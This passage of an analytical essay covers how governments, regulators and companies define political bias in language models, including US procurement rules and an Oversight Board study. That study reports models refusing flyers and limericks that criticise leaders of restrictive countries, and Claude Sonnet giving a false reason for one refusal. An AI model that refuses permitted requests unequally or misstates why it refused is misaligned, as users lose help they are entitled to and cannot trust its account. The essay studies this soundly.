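The consensus policies also contain value judgements. One would require children to be vaccinated before they attend public school. Experts agree that vaccines are safe and effective, but that doesn't settle when the state may compel parents to vaccinate their children. The choice of α is also a value judgement. A trustee that gave the distant future nearly full weight might recommend surgery to the 81-year-old father, because his dread of the next few months would hardly count. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they wanted a trustee.

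### US rules for the models that government buys

President Trump signed the executive order in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
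- Ideological neutrality forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In the order, the government argues that social agendas make a model less accurate and that it has a duty not to buy such models. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. It also accepts that it should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

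The image generator is an easy case because accurate pictures would have satisfied both principles, but the order gives no rule for cases where the two conflict. The neutrality principle bars developers only from *intentionally* building in partisan judgements. A developer whose model picked up a left lean from web pages could argue that it had done nothing intentional. That would be harder to argue for a developer that deliberately trained its model back towards the centre.

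In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

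The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, proposed stricter terms in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would write both principles into contracts. Vendors that lost a contract for breaking them would have to pay for removing the model. The government could test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. The draft omitted the order's exception for partisan judgements that users request or can see.

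A June redraft was narrower, focusing on language models that process government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Companies still objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models. Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out open models, whose publishers may have no relationship with the government. A contractors' coalition said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". These objections mostly concern who should be liable, but companies also complained that the principles were vague.

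GSA removed most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from the clause before issuing it at the end of September 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause caps their liability for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order. GSA said it had used public comments to clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable.

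The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Contractors must also supply their methods of testing for the "unbiased AI principles" on request, though the clause no longer lists those principles (Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

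The softer clause didn't change the executive order. On October 20, the day after the clause became mandatory, the Pentagon issued templates for putting both principles into its contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a separate proposal that applies beyond government purchases. Under it, a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological aims. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that a company could avoid liability by disclosing those aims prominently enough to change what users expect. A company could then openly sell a conservative or progressive chatbot, which seems fairer than requiring every model to meet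 one definition of neutrality.

But someone still has to decide what an undistorted answer would be. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues in joint comments that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission an arbiter of accuracy. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the proposal gives companies little guidance about what is forbidden.

### When models won't criticise a king

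Governments can also influence answers without writing any rules for AI, because their censorship affects what people publish and what companies consider risky. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds, looked for signs of this in ten models from six companies. Its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

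In March 2026, the researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders, institutions and governments. They also asked for yes-or-no opinions and for material about violence. They made all the requests in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused 34 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. For opinions, the refusal rate was 41 percent for both groups. The gap also varied greatly between models:

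| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to write the flyer about Xi included the false explanation that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" in a protest context either. Whatever the cause, this is a clear failure to treat the leaders equally.

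The study doesn't show that any government caused the refusals, and the Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which counts against the simplest explanation, that models have absorbed national speech laws. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. Models may be avoiding subjects that their training text treats as sensitive, whether or not criticism is illegal in the place concerned.

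Concern for the user's safety could explain some of the other refusals. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably suppose that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison. The Oversight Board warns that models might also refuse to help demonstrators in Brisbane who oppose the Chinese government, but none of its prompts described such a protest. Requesting the same flyer for protests in Bangkok and Brisbane would show how much the danger to the user matters. That danger probably isn't the whole explanation, since a user in Australia who asks for a limerick isn't taking part in a protest.

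The models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. For restrictive governments, 57 percent of these answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments, so they may reflect the danger of protesting rather than support for the government. Llama, for example, advised against protesting in all five restrictive places, but it also advised against supporting their authorities whenever it gave an opinion on that.

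DeepSeek's opinions suggest state influence more strongly. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 opinions it gave about them. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its opinions about China but favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2 percent. These figures don't show whether the Chinese company followed official demands or the models learned the position from their training text. Researchers who tested how Chinese state media affects models found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to the Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026). Censorship can therefore influence a model even if no government intends it to.

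Refusals are also just the most visible kind of restriction. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish them from "soft censorship", where a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. The Oversight Board counted a neutral flyer as a refusal, but a flyer that criticised Beijing's traffic and left out its political prisoners would have counted as compliance.

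In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the Oversight Board's data with the FTC's proposal, in which all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The Board's main recommendation is that companies disclose government requests that affect their models and tell users when a law or company policy has shaped an answer. That would help with deliberate restrictions, but a company can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed, so it would also have to test its models for such influences.

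### What companies count as bias

Companies also set their own standards, which differ on whether a model should give political opinions. OpenAI's political bias evaluation of October 2025 counts five kinds of behaviour as bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, emphasising one side where several are legitimate, amplifying the user's political slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and declining political questions without good reason. Anthropic's even-handedness test, published a month later, uses pairs of matched prompts. It compares the quality of the two replies, checks whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and measures how often the model refuses. The Oversight Board notes that xAI's stated aim is to "maximize" user control.

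The same answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. When the Oversight Board asked whether Turkey's president had done a good job and required a yes or no, Grok 4 Fast answered "No" and Claude Sonnet declined to choose. Grok did what the user asked, which fits xAI's aim, but OpenAI's evaluation could count the answer as the model's own opinion. Anthropic's test could not show whether either model was uneven without a matching request from the president's supporters.

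OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests mainly measure equal treatment, so a model could do well on them while giving both sides the same wrong figure. The companies also choose the prompts and grading rules themselves. A good score therefore shows that a model meets its developer's definition of fairness, which users may not share.

### Who should set the standard?

A government can reasonably set conditions for the models it buys, as any large customer can. It is less suited to set a standard for everyone, because it takes part in many of the disputes the standard would cover. The 2025 order uses DEI as its example of a dogma, and a later president could replace that example and keep the rest of the text. Companies can more easily test each new version of a model and correct it quickly, but they have a commercial reason to choose tests that their models pass.

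Professional bodies have the best claim to authority on factual questions in their fields. A society of vascular surgeons, for example, could publish the risk of death from aneurysm repair in an 81-year-old and state how certain the figure is. But professional guidance can be wrong for a long time, as it was with the race adjustment for kidney function. Questions of value, such as how much the father's dread of recovery should count, are better left to the user.

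Independent auditors can check whether a model gets the facts right and leaves those choices to users, and they have less reason than a vendor to hide a bad result. But they also have to choose a baseline, as the Washington Post did when it graded every answer for balance. Auditors should therefore publish their grading rules and the models' answers, so that people who prefer another baseline can regrade them. Auditors may need to keep some prompts secret until the test is over, because developers could otherwise train on them. Governments may need to do the same with their benchmarks, but they should publish them afterward so that outsiders can check them for slant.

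Dividing the work this way seems better than giving all of it to one authority, but it doesn't settle who classifies the questions. For a disputed subject such as unconscious bias, an auditor could grade each answer twice, once for accuracy and once for balance, and publish both grades. If a model did well on one and badly on the other, readers could see that the verdict depended on how the auditor classified the question.
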